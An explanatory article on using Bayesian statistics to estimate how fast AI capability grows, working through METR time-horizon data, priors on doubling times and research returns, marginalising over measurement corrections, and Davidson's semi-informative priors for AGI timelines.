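# Estimating how fast AI capability is growing from noisy and incomplete indicators: Bayesian methods and their record

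## What is being estimated, and from what evidence

AI capability grows when AI systems become able to do work that earlier systems could not, and many predictions about AI depend on how fast this happens. For example, a forecast of when a system could carry out a month of engineering work uses a present level of capability and an assumed rate of increase. Forecasters cannot measure this rate directly, so they estimate it from test results, timings of human professionals on the same tasks, company accounts and engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, all of which are imperfect. Bayesian statistics is one way to make the estimate. A forecaster writes down how plausible each growth rate seemed before seeing the data, then combines this with how well each rate would account for the data. The result is a probability for every range of growth rates instead of a single figure.

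### Two growth parameters

Forecasters use "growth" to mean two different unknowns. The simpler one is a rate, the number of times a measured capability doubles in a year. Its inverse is the doubling time. If the longest job that AI systems can usually finish goes from one hour to four hours in twelve months, capability on that measure has doubled twice, and the doubling time is six months. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced this kind of measurement, gave a doubling time of about seven months since 2019. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that an updated set of tasks yields 196 days for 2019 to 2025 (95% interval 162 to 223) but 131 days for the period since 2023 (107 to 161), and the two intervals do not overlap. A doubling time therefore applies to a particular measure and period, and a forecaster has to name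 both.

The other unknown is the returns to research effort, r, which is the number of times research output doubles when research input doubles. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, take the number of AI researchers as the input and software efficiency (how well an AI algorithm uses computing power) as the output. If doubling the number of researchers doubles efficiency, r is 1, and if it quadruples efficiency, r is 2. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) shows that when input and output both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of output divided by the growth rate of input. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* uses cumulative input rather than yearly input, on the ground that today's technology builds on all the effort so far. Under steady growth this doesn't change r, because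 the running total grows at the same rate as the yearly amount.

The value 1 matters because of what happens once AI systems do the research themselves. Better software then amounts to more researchers. With r above 1, a doubling of research input more than doubles the software, the better software supplies more than another doubling of input, and progress speeds up round after round. With r below 1, each round adds less than the one before and the loop fizzles out. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use the term self-sustaining acceleration for progress that speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. (Research also needs computing power for experiments, and a shortage of it could weaken the loop even where r is high.)

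A growth rate alone does not determine r. Suppose software efficiency grows at 60% a year. If that took 40% annual growth in research input, r is 1.5; if it took 80%, r is 0.75. The same record of progress can therefore have opposite implications for the future.

### Capability, indicators and auxiliary quantities

Statisticians call the ability behind a system's scores a latent capability, because they can't observe it directly and must infer it from what the system does. An indicator is a measured quantity used as evidence of that capability. The best-known indicator of AI progress is the time horizon, which METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, estimates for leading AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task that an AI system is expected to complete with a given probability, usually 50%, where length is the time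 a human expert needs. One of the original paper's main authors, writing for METR, points out that AI systems are usually much faster than people at the tasks they solve, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that a system works alone for two hours.

METR estimates a system's horizon by running the system several times on a suite of 228 software tasks. Systems mostly succeed on the short tasks and mostly fail on the long ones. METR fits a curve of success rate against task length, and the horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

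An estimate of an AI system's time horizon depends on the choice of tasks as well as on the system's successes and failures. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a statistical reanalysis of METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) define the horizon relative to a distribution of tasks from which the suite is a sample. Without that distribution, there is no quantity to estimate. The choice of tasks can change the result greatly. According to a METR author, a follow-up study found horizons for visual computer use that were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

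Finally, the horizon depends on how long the tasks take people. METR typically had about four engineers attempt each task and combined the times of those who succeeded. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR could not get valid timings for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. If a system passes half of the tasks labelled as two hours long, but people actually need three hours for them, its horizon is three hours, not two. True task length is an auxiliary quantity, which forecasters need only to interpret a system's successes.

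Other indicators also depend on auxiliary quantities. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) writes any benchmark score as the joint product of the AI system, the test version, the prompting set-up, the computing budget and the grading procedure, plus an error term. A change in any of these can move the score without a change in latent capability.

Besides the time horizon, three indicators recur in forecasts. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI's *Overview* explains that this allows comparisons across periods long enough for any single benchmark to become too easy. Uplift is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up a person's or an organisation's work. Revenue, which is what customers pay AI companies, is evidence that the systems are useful, but it also depends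 on prices and on how quickly firms adopt new tools.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that every available measure is related to capability but not identical to it, so a small step in a benchmark score can reflect a large step in ability, or the reverse. The choice of measure also affects which growth parameter makes sense. A time horizon can double, because two hours is twice one hour. The ECI has no natural zero, because Epoch AI fixes the scale by assigning scores to two reference systems. Its growth can therefore be given in points per year, but not meaningfully as a doubling time.

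### Bayes' rule

Write $g$ for the growth parameter and $y$ for the data. Bayes' rule is

$$p(g \mid y) = \frac{p(y \mid g)\; p(g)}{p(y)}$$

where the vertical bar means "given". The term $p(g)$ is the prior, the probability of each value of $g$ before the forecaster uses these data. The term $p(y \mid g)$ is the likelihood: how probable the observed data would be if $g$ had that value. On the left stands the posterior, the probability of each value of $g$ with the data taken into account. The denominator is the same for every $g$ and only makes the probabilities add up to one. In words, the posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood. If the data are three times as probable under a doubling time of four months as under one of seven months, the odds of four months against seven triple, whatever they were before.

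When data are plentiful, the likelihood dominates and the prior hardly matters, but data on research returns are seldom plentiful. Erdil and colleagues count at least three unknown parameters in the standard equation, before accounting for noise. They recommend Bayesian methods where data are scarce because these methods at least quantify the uncertainty, provided the statistical model is not too badly wrong.

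A forecaster usually reports the posterior as a central value with a credible interval, a range that holds a stated share of the posterior probability. For each system's ECI, Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the posterior mean and a 90% credible interval, from the 5th percentile to the 95th. The two reference systems have no interval because Epoch AI fixes their scores, and every other interval describes a position relative to them.

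Auxiliary quantities enter through the likelihood. Let $u$ be one of them, say the true length of a task. Nobody knows $u$, so the forecaster averages over it:

$$p(y \mid g) = \int p(y \mid g, u)\; p(u)\; du$$

Read aloud: take each possible true length in turn, ask how probable the data would be if that were the length, weight the answer by how probable that length is, and add everything up. This is called marginalising. (The formula assumes that beliefs about task length do not depend on the growth rate.)

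An invented example shows why this step matters. METR labels a task as one hour long, but its true length might be half an hour (probability 25%), one hour (50%) or two hours (25%). A weak system would succeed 30% of the time on a half-hour task, 10% on a one-hour task and 2% on a two-hour task. Its chance of success on the task with the uncertain label is 0.25 × 30% + 0.5 × 10% + 0.25 × 2% = 13%. A forecaster who took the label as exact would expect 10% and attribute the extra successes to ability that the system does not have. Tasks that take people equally long are not equally hard for AI systems, so Nguyen and Fithian similarly average the probability of success over the distribution of difficulty at a given length.

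### Four sources of uncertainty

Sampling noise comes from having a limited number of tasks and attempts, and it shrinks as tasks are added. A system that truly succeeds half the time on some kind of task will pass between 8 and 12 out of 20 independent tasks in about 74% of trials.

Measurement error is different because running AI systems more times does not reduce it. If METR's engineers were slower than typical professionals, every horizon on the chart would be too long, however often METR ran each system. An error that lengthens all tasks by the same factor raises every horizon by that factor and does not affect the doubling time, but an error confined to the long tasks would change it. Most of the longer tasks lack human timings, as Tom Cunningham remarked to his METR colleague, so a systematic mistake about their length could lead METR to misjudge how much progress accelerated in 2025.

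Individual systems also scatter around the trend. If one company releases a small, cheap system in the same month as another releases its largest, the first would fall below the trend line and the second above it, even with perfect measurement. This scatter matters a great deal for predicting the next release but much less for estimating the long-run rate. Suppose horizons rise a thousandfold, which is about ten doublings. A twofold error in the horizon at one end adds or removes one doubling, which changes the estimated doubling time by only about a tenth. For this reason, the METR author stands by the slope of the long-run trend but disclaims precision about any one system.

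The last source of uncertainty is the statistical model itself: the shape of the curve that links success to task length, the shape of growth over time, and the relevance of the tasks. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a Bayesian refit of the same data, estimates a doubling time of about 4.3 months, with a 95% credible interval of 3.7 to 5.1, assuming steady exponential growth. But that is only one of four reasonable growth curves that fit the past equally well and disagree strongly about the future, and the interval doesn't include the uncertainty about which curve is right.

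Published error bars usually account for sampling noise and not much else. METR calculates its intervals by bootstrapping. It randomly redraws task families, then tasks, then attempts from its own data, refits the curve each time, and reports the range that holds 95% of the results. These are confidence intervals and involve no prior. They have often spanned a factor of about two in each direction. They account for chance in which tasks are in the suite, but not for noise in the task lengths or the choice of success curve, as METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains. Redrawing from a suite of software tasks also can't show how a system would do at other kinds of work. Epoch AI's intervals cover a little more, because its statistical model estimates a separate amount of noise for each benchmark, but they are still calculated on the assumption that the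 model has the right form.

### Calibration, and intervals that are narrow and wrong

A forecaster is well calibrated if events she gives a 90% probability happen about 90% of the time. Likewise, about nine in ten of her 90% intervals should contain the true value. Calibration is a property of a long run of forecasts, so a single miss does not refute it. Well-calibrated intervals can still be too wide to be of much use.

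An interval can also be narrow and wrong, because repeating a measurement reduces sampling noise but not an error that all the readings share. If a kitchen scale reads 50 grams heavy, averaging a hundred weighings of a bag of flour gives a tight interval around the wrong weight, and another thousand weighings make it tighter.

Something similar seems to have happened with time horizons. METR concluded in March 2026 that reasonable changes to its analysis generally left the results inside its published intervals, but that check concentrated on the most capable system of the time, whose interval was very wide. Nguyen and Fithian later found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI systems, whereas the usual curve assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of task length. When they used a more flexible curve, the estimates for systems with horizons of 2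 to 15 minutes changed substantially, and some moved outside METR's 95% intervals. METR's resampling could not have revealed this problem, because it fitted the usual curve to every resampled dataset.

Their estimates could also be wrong, and no one can observe a system's true horizon to check them, but statisticians can test predictions about things they can observe. Nguyen and Fithian withheld whole families of tasks, fitted each statistical model to the rest, and scored its predictions on the withheld tasks. Their curves predicted success better than the straight-line version on all twelve of their measures, with the largest gains for systems in that 2-to-15-minute range.

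## One complete update, worked by hand

When the prior and the likelihood are both normal distributions (bell curves), Bayes' rule takes only a few lines of arithmetic. Let $g$ be the number of times METR's 50% time horizon doubles per year. The data are the horizons of two Anthropic AI models. METR has measured many more, but using two keeps the calculation short enough to do by hand.

Suppose a forecaster starts with a normal prior for $g$ with mean 1.8 and standard deviation 0.6. The mean corresponds to 203 days per doubling, and the 95% range runs from 123 to 585 days. The mean and standard deviation are assumed here, and justifying a prior is a separate problem. But the prior must not come from the same two measurements, or they would be counted twice.

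### From two horizons to an observed slope

In January 2026, METR (2026) published a table of horizons from its enlarged task suite. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes (95% interval 32 to 106), and Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes (95% interval 170 to 729). Anthropic released the second model 273 days after the first, a gap of $T = 273/365 = 0.748$ years.

Each doubling adds exactly 1 to a base-2 logarithm, so the number of doublings between the two models is

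$$d = \log_2 320 - \log_2 60 = 8.322 - 5.907 = 2.415$$

Subtracting also removes the level of the trend, about which this forecaster has no prior opinion.

The standard errors come from the intervals. A 95% interval of a normal distribution reaches 1.96 standard errors to each side, so its full width is 3.92 standard errors:

$$s_1 = \frac{\log_2 106 - \log_2 32}{3.92} = \frac{1.728}{3.92} = 0.441 \qquad s_2 = \frac{\log_2 729 - \log_2 170}{3.92} = \frac{2.100}{3.92} = 0.536$$

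Both are in doublings. This step is approximate because METR's intervals come from resampling, and the interval for Opus 4.5 extends further above the estimate than below it, even on the logarithmic scale.

If the two errors are independent, their variances add, and the error of the difference is $\sqrt{0.441^2 + 0.536^2} = 0.694$. Dividing by the elapsed time turns both numbers into yearly rates:

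$$b = \frac{2.415}{0.748} = 3.23 \qquad s = \frac{0.694}{0.748} = 0.93$$

The observed slope $b$ is therefore 3.23 doublings a year, with a standard error of 0.93. A forecaster who treated the measurements as exact would divide 365 by 3.23 and get a doubling time of 113 days. Commentators often estimate the trend from the point estimates in much this way. For example, *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post on the January table, gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months, based on trend lines through the recent models.

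### Combining the slope with the prior

Write $m_0 = 1.8$ and $s_0 = 0.6$ for the prior's mean and standard deviation. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood adds their exponents:

$$p(g \mid b) \propto \exp\left[-\frac{(g - m_0)^2}{2 s_0^2} - \frac{(b - g)^2}{2 s^2}\right]$$

Statisticians call one divided by a variance a precision. Let $w_0 = 1/s_0^2$ be the precision of the prior and $w = 1/s^2$ that of the slope. Multiplying out the squares and collecting the terms that contain $g$ gives

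$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(w_0 + w)\,g^2 - 2\,(w_0 m_0 + w b)\,g\right] + \text{constant} = -\tfrac{1}{2}(w_0 + w)(g - m)^2 + \text{constant}$$

$$\text{where}\quad m = \frac{w_0 m_0 + w b}{w_0 + w}$$

This is the exponent of another normal distribution. Its precision is the sum of the two precisions, and its mean $m$ is an average of the prior mean and the observed slope, each weighted by its precision. With the numbers put in:

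$$w_0 = \frac{1}{0.6^2} = 2.78 \qquad w = \frac{1}{0.928^2} = 1.16$$

$$m = \frac{2.78 \times 1.8 + 1.16 \times 3.23}{2.78 + 1.16} = 2.22 \qquad \text{standard deviation} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{3.94}} = 0.50$$

The update moves the forecaster's best estimate from 1.8 doublings a year to 2.22, or from 203 days per doubling to 164. The 95% credible interval for $g$ is 1.23 to 3.21, which is 114 to 296 days per doubling. The interval is lopsided in days because the doubling time is the inverse of $g$, and 164 days is the median. The probability that growth is at least as fast as the raw slope is now only about 2%.

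The measurements get 29% of the weight here and the prior 71%. The prior gets this much weight, even though it is stipulated, because nine months is a short time over which to measure a slope when the measurement at each end has an error of half a doubling.

METR's change of task suite shows how much the error bars matter. On the older suite of 170 tasks, the same two models had horizons of 56 minutes (28 to 94) and 289 minutes (110 to 1,268). The slope is 3.17, almost the same as before, but its error is 1.34 instead of 0.93, so the measurements get only 17% of the weight and the posterior doubling time is 180 days. Most of the 16-day difference arises because adding longer tasks to the suite narrowed the interval for Opus 4.5.

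More models would also help. METR's trend since 2023 is 131 days per doubling, or about 2.79 doublings a year, with an error near 0.29. Combined with the same prior, it would get 81% of the weight and give a posterior of about 140 days. The forecaster couldn't then add the two-model slope as further evidence, because the trend already includes both models.

In March 2026 METR corrected the January horizons by removing a penalty term that had made its success curves too shallow. This lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less. If it had lowered Opus 4.5's horizon by the full 20% and left Claude 3.7 Sonnet's unchanged, the posterior would be 174 days. The cases below still use the January figures.

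### Changing one assumption at a time

The calculation assumed independent errors, but METR gave both models the same tasks. If the tasks happen to be easy for their length, every model's estimated horizon will be too long. For this reason, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* describes the errors as highly correlated between models.

A correlation $\rho$ between the errors enters the variance of the difference with a minus sign:

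$$s_1^2 + s_2^2 - 2\rho\, s_1 s_2$$

If the correlation $\rho$ between the two models' errors is assumed to be 0.5, the variance of the difference is $0.194 + 0.287 - 0.236 = 0.245$. The error of the slope falls from 0.93 to 0.66, the weight of the measurements rises to 45%, and the posterior doubling time is 149 days. The slope's error falls because the error that the two models share cancels when one is subtracted from the other. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found a similar cancellation in a reanalysis of human task times. A systematic error as large as the spread between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

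The errors cancel only partly, because models differ in what they are good at. METR found that excluding the publicly available tasks lowered the horizon of the later Claude Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to about 7, almost entirely because this removed a few machine-learning optimisation problems on which the model did unusually well. An error of that kind affects only one model, so it remains in the estimated slope.

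The base case also assumed that both models lie exactly on the trend. Suppose true horizons scatter around it with a standard deviation of 0.4 doublings, which is also a stipulated number. A typical model lies about a third above the trend or a quarter below it. Each model adds $0.4^2 = 0.16$ to the variance of the difference, which rises from 0.481 to 0.801. The slope's error becomes 1.20 and the posterior becomes 175 days. If METR could measure both horizons perfectly, scatter alone would leave an error of 0.76 in the slope, and the posterior would be 155 days, still well above 113.

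The third change corrects for noise in the human timings, which probably makes METR's longest tasks look longer than they are. METR roughly estimates that this correction could lower leading models' horizons by about 30%, but could not rule out any reduction from 0 to 60%. The effect was small for models before Opus 4.5, so the correction here applies only to the later horizon. A 60% reduction is 1.32 doublings. Treating 0 to 1.32 as a 95% range, which is also a stipulation, gives a standard deviation of $1.32/3.92 = 0.34$.

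A 30% reduction takes $-\log_2 0.7 = 0.515$ doublings off the difference, which leaves 1.900 doublings and a slope of 2.54 doublings a year. The uncertainty about the correction adds $0.34^2 = 0.116$ to the variance of the difference, which raises the slope's error to 1.03. The posterior estimate is 1.99 doublings a year, or one doubling every 184 days.

| Case | Observed slope and error | Weight of the measurements | Posterior doubling time (95% interval) |
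|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 3.23 ± 0.93 | 29% | 164 days (114–296) |
| Errors correlated at 0.5 | 3.23 ± 0.66 | 45% | 149 days (110–232) |
| Scatter of 0.4 doublings per model | 3.23 ± 1.20 | 20% | 175 days (116–352) |
| Later horizon about 30% lower, uncertain | 2.54 ± 1.03 | 25% | 184 days (122–376) |
| All three changes together | 2.54 ± 1.10 | 23% | 185 days (122–390) |

The central estimates differ by at most 36 days, while even the narrowest interval is more than 120 days wide. Having only two models therefore matters more than the choice among these assumptions. That choice mostly affects the slow end of the interval, which ranges from 232 to 390 days.

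### Averaging over the correction, or plugging it in

Adding 0.116 to the variance was a way of marginalising over the uncertain correction, an auxiliary quantity. Let $u$ be the number of doublings by which METR overstates the later horizon. If the forecaster knew $u$, the observed difference $d$ would be normal around $gT + u$ with variance 0.481. Since $u$ is uncertain, with mean 0.515 and standard deviation 0.34, the forecaster averages this likelihood over the possible values of $u$. With normal distributions the result is also normal, with mean $gT + 0.515$ and variance $0.481 + 0.116 = 0.597$, where 0.116 is the variance of $u$.

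The data also change the forecaster's estimate of $u$. The prior and the expected correction together predicted a difference of $1.8 \times 0.748 + 0.515 = 1.86$ doublings, but the table shows 2.42. Either faster growth or a larger overstatement could explain the excess, so the update raises the estimates of both. The best guess for the correction goes from a 30% reduction to about 34%.

If the forecaster treated the 30% correction as known exactly, the slope would still be 2.54, but its error would return to 0.93, and the posterior would be 181 days instead of 184, with an interval of 121 to 354. This mistake has little effect because the uncertainty in the correction is small compared with the measurement errors.

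Using a single value for the correction understates the uncertainty more as the measurements improve. Suppose a much larger suite had cut the error of each horizon to 0.1 doublings. Plugging in 30% would then give 148 days with an interval of 129 to 172. Averaging over the correction would give 163 days with an interval of 122 to 244, about three times as wide. Better tests reduce the noise in $d$ but provide little information about $u$, so treating $u$ as known causes a growing share of the error. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* acknowledges this weakness in its Bayesian refit. The refit treats the human task times as known because METR's public data lack the individual timings, so its intervals are too narrow.

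### The same calculation on a grid

The precision formula works only for normal distributions. A grid works for any shape. The forecaster lists possible values of $g$, multiplies prior by likelihood at each one, and divides every product by their total. Here is the base case in steps of half a doubling a year, with the prior and the likelihood each scaled to a peak of 1:

| Doublings a year | Prior | Likelihood | Product | Posterior |
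|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.096 | 0.013 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 1.0 | 0.411 | 0.056 | 0.023 | 2.1% |
| 1.5 | 0.882 | 0.176 | 0.155 | 14.2% |
| 2.0 | 0.946 | 0.416 | 0.393 | 35.9% |
| 2.5 | 0.506 | 0.734 | 0.372 | 34.0% |
| 3.0 | 0.135 | 0.970 | 0.131 | 12.0% |
| 3.5 | 0.018 | 0.958 | 0.017 | 1.6% |
| 4.0 | 0.001 | 0.708 | 0.001 | 0.1% |

Multiplying each value by its posterior probability and adding the results gives a mean of 2.22, the same as the formula gives. The scaling doesn't matter, because any constant factor cancels in the division.

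The next prior has two peaks, so no single bell curve can represent it. An invented forecaster thinks it 70% likely that the old pace continues, at about 1.8 doublings a year, and 30% likely that the pace has doubled to about 3.6, with a standard deviation of 0.3 around each. On a finer grid, the same two measurements raise the probability of the faster pace from 30% to 54%. The posterior has one peak near 1.9 and another near 3.6, or roughly 190 and 100 days per doubling. Its mean is 2.8, but only about 4% of the probability lies between 2.5 and 3.1. A normal prior with the same overall mean and spread would have produced a single peak at 2.8. The forecaster should report both scenarios with their probabilities, because the average describes neither.

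A grid can also hold two unknowns, with rows for $g$ and columns for the correction $u$. Summing along each row then marginalises over $u$. The forecaster can set the prior to zero wherever the correction would lengthen the horizon, whereas the normal distribution used above gives that about a 7% chance. With 100 values for each unknown, the grid has 10,000 cells, which a computer can handle easily, but every further unknown multiplies the number of cells by 100.

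The Bayesian refit of METR's data estimates an ability for each AI system and a difficulty for each task. That makes hundreds of unknowns, too many for a grid, so the refit used Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws a sample from the posterior without visiting every combination of values. In the simplest version, the computer starts from one set of values for the unknowns and proposes a small random step. It then compares prior times likelihood at the new point and the old one. If the new point is more probable, the computer moves there. If the new point is a third as probable, the computer moves with probability one third and otherwise stays put. Only the ratio matters, so the computer never has to calculate the denominator of Bayes' rule. Over a long run, the walk spends time in each region in proportion to its posterior probability. The computer records the points it visits, and the middle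 95% of the recorded growth rates form a credible interval. Looking at the growth rates alone marginalises over all the other unknowns. A walk can get stuck, for example on one of two peaks, so forecasters start several from different places and check that they agree. The refit ran four walks, using a program called Stan.

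## Choosing a prior for the growth parameter

In the two-model example, the prior got 71% of the weight, so most of the answer came from two numbers the forecaster had assumed. To set a defensible prior, a forecaster has to choose the scale on which to express it, then its centre, width and tails.

### The scale

Treating every doubling time from 2 to 24 months as equally likely strongly favors slow growth, even if the forecaster means to express no strong opinion. Doubling times of 12 to 24 months, which correspond to between half a doubling and one doubling a year, get 55% of the probability because they cover 12 of the 22 months. Growth faster than 3 doublings a year, which means a doubling time of 2 to 4 months, gets only 9%. If the forecaster instead spreads the probability evenly over growth rates from 0.5 to 6 doublings a year, the limits are the same but growth faster than 3 doublings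 a year gets 55%.

The conflict arises because the doubling time in months is $D = 12/g$, and a change of variable multiplies the density by the slope of that relation:

$$p(g) = p(D)\left|\frac{dD}{dg}\right| = \frac{1}{22} \times \frac{12}{g^2}$$

A flat prior on $D$ is therefore 144 times as dense at 0.5 doublings a year as at 6.

A prior that is flat on a logarithmic scale avoids this conflict. Since $\log D = \log 12 - \log g$, a prior that is flat on $\log D$ is also flat on $\log g$. Between the same limits, this prior has a median of 6.9 months, or 1.7 doublings a year, and puts a 28% probability on growth faster than 3 doublings a year.

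Log-scale priors are common for positive quantities partly because they rule out negative values. The normal prior in the worked example put the probability of shrinking capability at only 0.1%, but doubling its standard deviation would have raised that to 7%. A log scale also measures distance in factors, so half as fast and twice as fast are equally far from the centre. Even a flat prior on the log scale is not neutral, since it makes growth of 0.5 to 1 doubling a year as likely as growth of 3 to 6.

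### Centre, width and tails

A prior that forms a bell curve on a log scale is defined by its median and by a factor that measures its spread. One way to choose both is to use a reference class, a group of similar past cases. Erdil and colleagues collected doubling times for software efficiency in four fields: 9 months for computer vision, 11 months for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), 2 years for programs that solve logic problems, and 6.3 years for linear programming, a kind of mathematical optimisation. Their geometric mean is 20.6 months, and the typical spread around it is a factor of 2.6. A prior with this median and spread has a 95% range from 3.1 months to 11.4 years.

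This is a rough prior for METR's time horizons, because software efficiency and task length are different quantities and four cases are too few to estimate the spread precisely. But it comes from outside METR's data, which may not be true of the prior in the worked example.

The prior's tails determine what happens when the data contradict it. Suppose a forecaster expects 1.8 ± 0.6 doublings a year, and a large new dataset then shows 5 ± 0.6. With a normal prior, the posterior is centred at 3.4, and its 95% interval of 2.6 to 4.2 excludes both the forecaster's original estimate and the new one. Such thin tails are right only for a forecaster who would rather doubt the measurements than give up the prior. A Cauchy distribution has a similar peak, but its tails fall so slowly that its variance is infinite. With a Cauchy prior that has the same centre and quartiles, the posterior mean is about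 4.75.

### The prior that a choice implies

A forecaster often sets priors on the parameters of an equation when the question is about some combination of them. Erdil and colleagues estimate the returns to research effort, r, from an equation for the growth of research output $A$ with research input $I$:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta A^{-\beta} I^{\lambda}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ describes how strongly progress responds to more research at a given moment, and $\beta$ describes how much harder progress becomes as $A$ rises. The constant $\theta$ sets the overall pace, and $r = \lambda/\beta$.

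For fields with very little data, they gave $\lambda$ and $\beta$ independent half-Cauchy priors, which are the positive half of a Cauchy distribution centred on zero:

$$p(x) = \frac{2}{\pi(1 + x^2)}, \qquad x > 0$$

This distribution has a median of 1 and a 90% range of about 0.08 to 12.7. It keeps its shape when $x$ is replaced by $1/x$, so the ratio $\lambda/\beta$ behaves like a product of two such variables. The implied prior on r is

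$$p(r) = \frac{4}{\pi^2}\,\frac{\ln r}{r^2 - 1}$$

The prior on r also has a median of 1, but its 90% range runs from 0.0267 to 37.5. The upper end is about 1,400 times the lower end, compared with about 160 times for each exponent. Integrating the density gives a 27% chance that r lies between 0.5 and 2 and a 13% chance that it exceeds 10. If r were 10, doubling the number of researchers would multiply software efficiency by 1,024, which hardly anyone believes. A single observation narrowed this prior greatly in all four software fields, but looking at the two exponents separately would not have shown how wide it was.

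The implied prior can also favour one answer. Suppose a forecaster gives $\lambda$ a uniform prior between 0 and 1, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work, and $\beta$ a uniform prior between 0 and 3. Then r exceeds 1 only when $\lambda$ exceeds $\beta$, which has a probability of one sixth. The forecaster has given odds of five to one against self-sustaining acceleration without considering the question. Forecasters should therefore calculate the implied prior for the target itself.

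Erdil and colleagues faced a subtler version of the same problem. The parameter $\theta$ has units, so its prior depends on the time scale used to express it. They chose a scale that made steady exponential growth the typical outcome under the prior. With only one observation per field, this choice mattered a good deal, because the update tended to account for progress slower than the chosen scale partly through a low r.

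### Davidson's semi-informative priors

The most thoroughly developed prior in AI forecasting is for the date when artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), Davidson estimated the probability of AGI by 2036, defining AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. The unknown parameter is the yearly chance of developing AGI, $p$, and choosing a prior for it poses the same problem as choosing one for a growth rate.

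He starts from a rule that Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for events that have never yet happened, or never yet failed to happen. Treat each year since 1956, when AI research began as a field, as a trial with the same unknown chance $p$ of producing AGI, and let every value of $p$ from 0 to 1 be equally likely beforehand. After $n$ failures the posterior is proportional to $(1-p)^n$, and its mean is $1/(n+2)$. After 64 failed years, the chance of success in the next year is therefore 1/66. The chance that all of the next 16 years fail is

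$$\frac{65}{66} \times \frac{66}{67} \times \cdots \times \frac{80}{81} = \frac{65}{81} = 0.80$$

which leaves a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

Davidson rejects the 20% estimate for 2036 because of what the same prior implies for 1956. It gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91% within ten years, although ambitious research projects rarely succeed that quickly. The ten-year figure also depends on the arbitrary choice of trial length, and is 83% with two-year trials and 99% with monthly ones. The 2036 estimate hardly changes with trial length, so this problem would have been missed by looking at that estimate alone. But some of the initial optimism remains after 64 failed trials, so a more realistic starting point also lowers the 2036 estimate.

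His remedy is to replace the flat prior with a beta distribution, proportional to $p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}$. The numbers $a$ and $b$ act like successes and failures that the forecaster had already seen before the first real trial, and Davidson calls them virtual successes and virtual failures. Laplace's rule has one of each. The expected chance of success starts at $a/(a+b)$, the first-trial probability, and after $n$ failures it is

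$$\frac{a}{a+b+n}$$

The first-trial probability sets the centre of the prior, and the number of virtual successes sets its width. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) illustrates the effect of virtual successes with a first-trial probability of 1/100. After 100 failures, a forecaster who began with one virtual success lowers the estimate to 1/200, while one who began with ten lowers it only to 1/110. Davidson prefers between half a virtual success and one, because he thinks fewer would make the updates too large and more would make them too small.

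He uses four reference classes to estimate the first-trial probability. The first is eleven ambitious goals that scientific fields achieved, which took a median of 75 years. After allowing for fields that failed, he gets a cautious estimate of 1/300, which means a 25% chance of success within a century. The rarity of technologies that transformed work and society suggests an upper limit of 1/130, and mathematical conjectures get solved at a rate of about 1/170 a year. He also argues for an upper limit of about 1/100 because a higher figure would predict an implausible number of breakthroughs among the technologies that researchers were trying to build in 2020. He considers all these arguments weak and settles on 1/300, within a range of 1/1,000 to 1/100.

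A first-trial probability of 1/300 and one virtual success imply 299 virtual failures. The chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036 is then $1 - 363/379$, or 4.2%. His range for the first-trial probability gives a chance of 1.5% to 9%. Halving the number of virtual successes lowers the 4.2% estimate only to 3.6%.

Davidson also counted trials by growth in the total research effort and in the computing power used for the largest systems. Both were growing fast, so more trials fit into the years to 2036, and the central estimates rose to 8% and 15%. He averaged the three versions, gave some weight to AGI being impossible, and arrived at 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%. Assuming no AGI by the end of 2025, the central estimate fell to 4.6%. In the version with yearly trials, nearly all of the corresponding fall comes from having five fewer years left, because five more failures add little evidence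 to the first 64.

One objection is that AI development is not a series of similar trials, since nobody could have built AGI in 1957 and each advance depends on earlier ones. Davidson replies that a later starting date reduces the problem, and that the trials are only a way of producing a reasonable spread of dates. His more substantial reply uses models in which AGI requires several independent achievements. Holding the chance of success within the first century fixed, he finds that the chance by 2036 rises from 4.2% to 5.4% with two required achievements and to 6.9% with a hundred. The increase occurs because these models move probability from the earliest years to later ones.

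This reply works only for a forecaster who has no idea how many achievements are still missing. Davidson shows that if three independent achievements were known to be missing after 64 years of attempts, Laplace's 20% would drop to 0.8%. He accepts this limitation because his prior deliberately leaves out what AI systems have been able to do so far, which is meant to be added afterwards as evidence.

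### Counting evidence twice

The prior and the data are harder to keep separate when both come from the same chart. The prior in the two-model example was centred on 203 days per doubling, close to the seven-month trend that METR published in March 2025. METR fitted that trend to a series of models that included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the two models in the example. A forecaster who took the prior from the trend would use Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice, although the calculation treats the prior and the slope as independent evidence.

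The damage is easiest to see when a forecaster uses the whole slope twice, by taking the posterior from the worked example as a new prior and applying the same two horizons again. The estimate then changes from 164 days (114 to 296) to 149 days (110 to 231), and the interval narrows although METR has measured nothing new.

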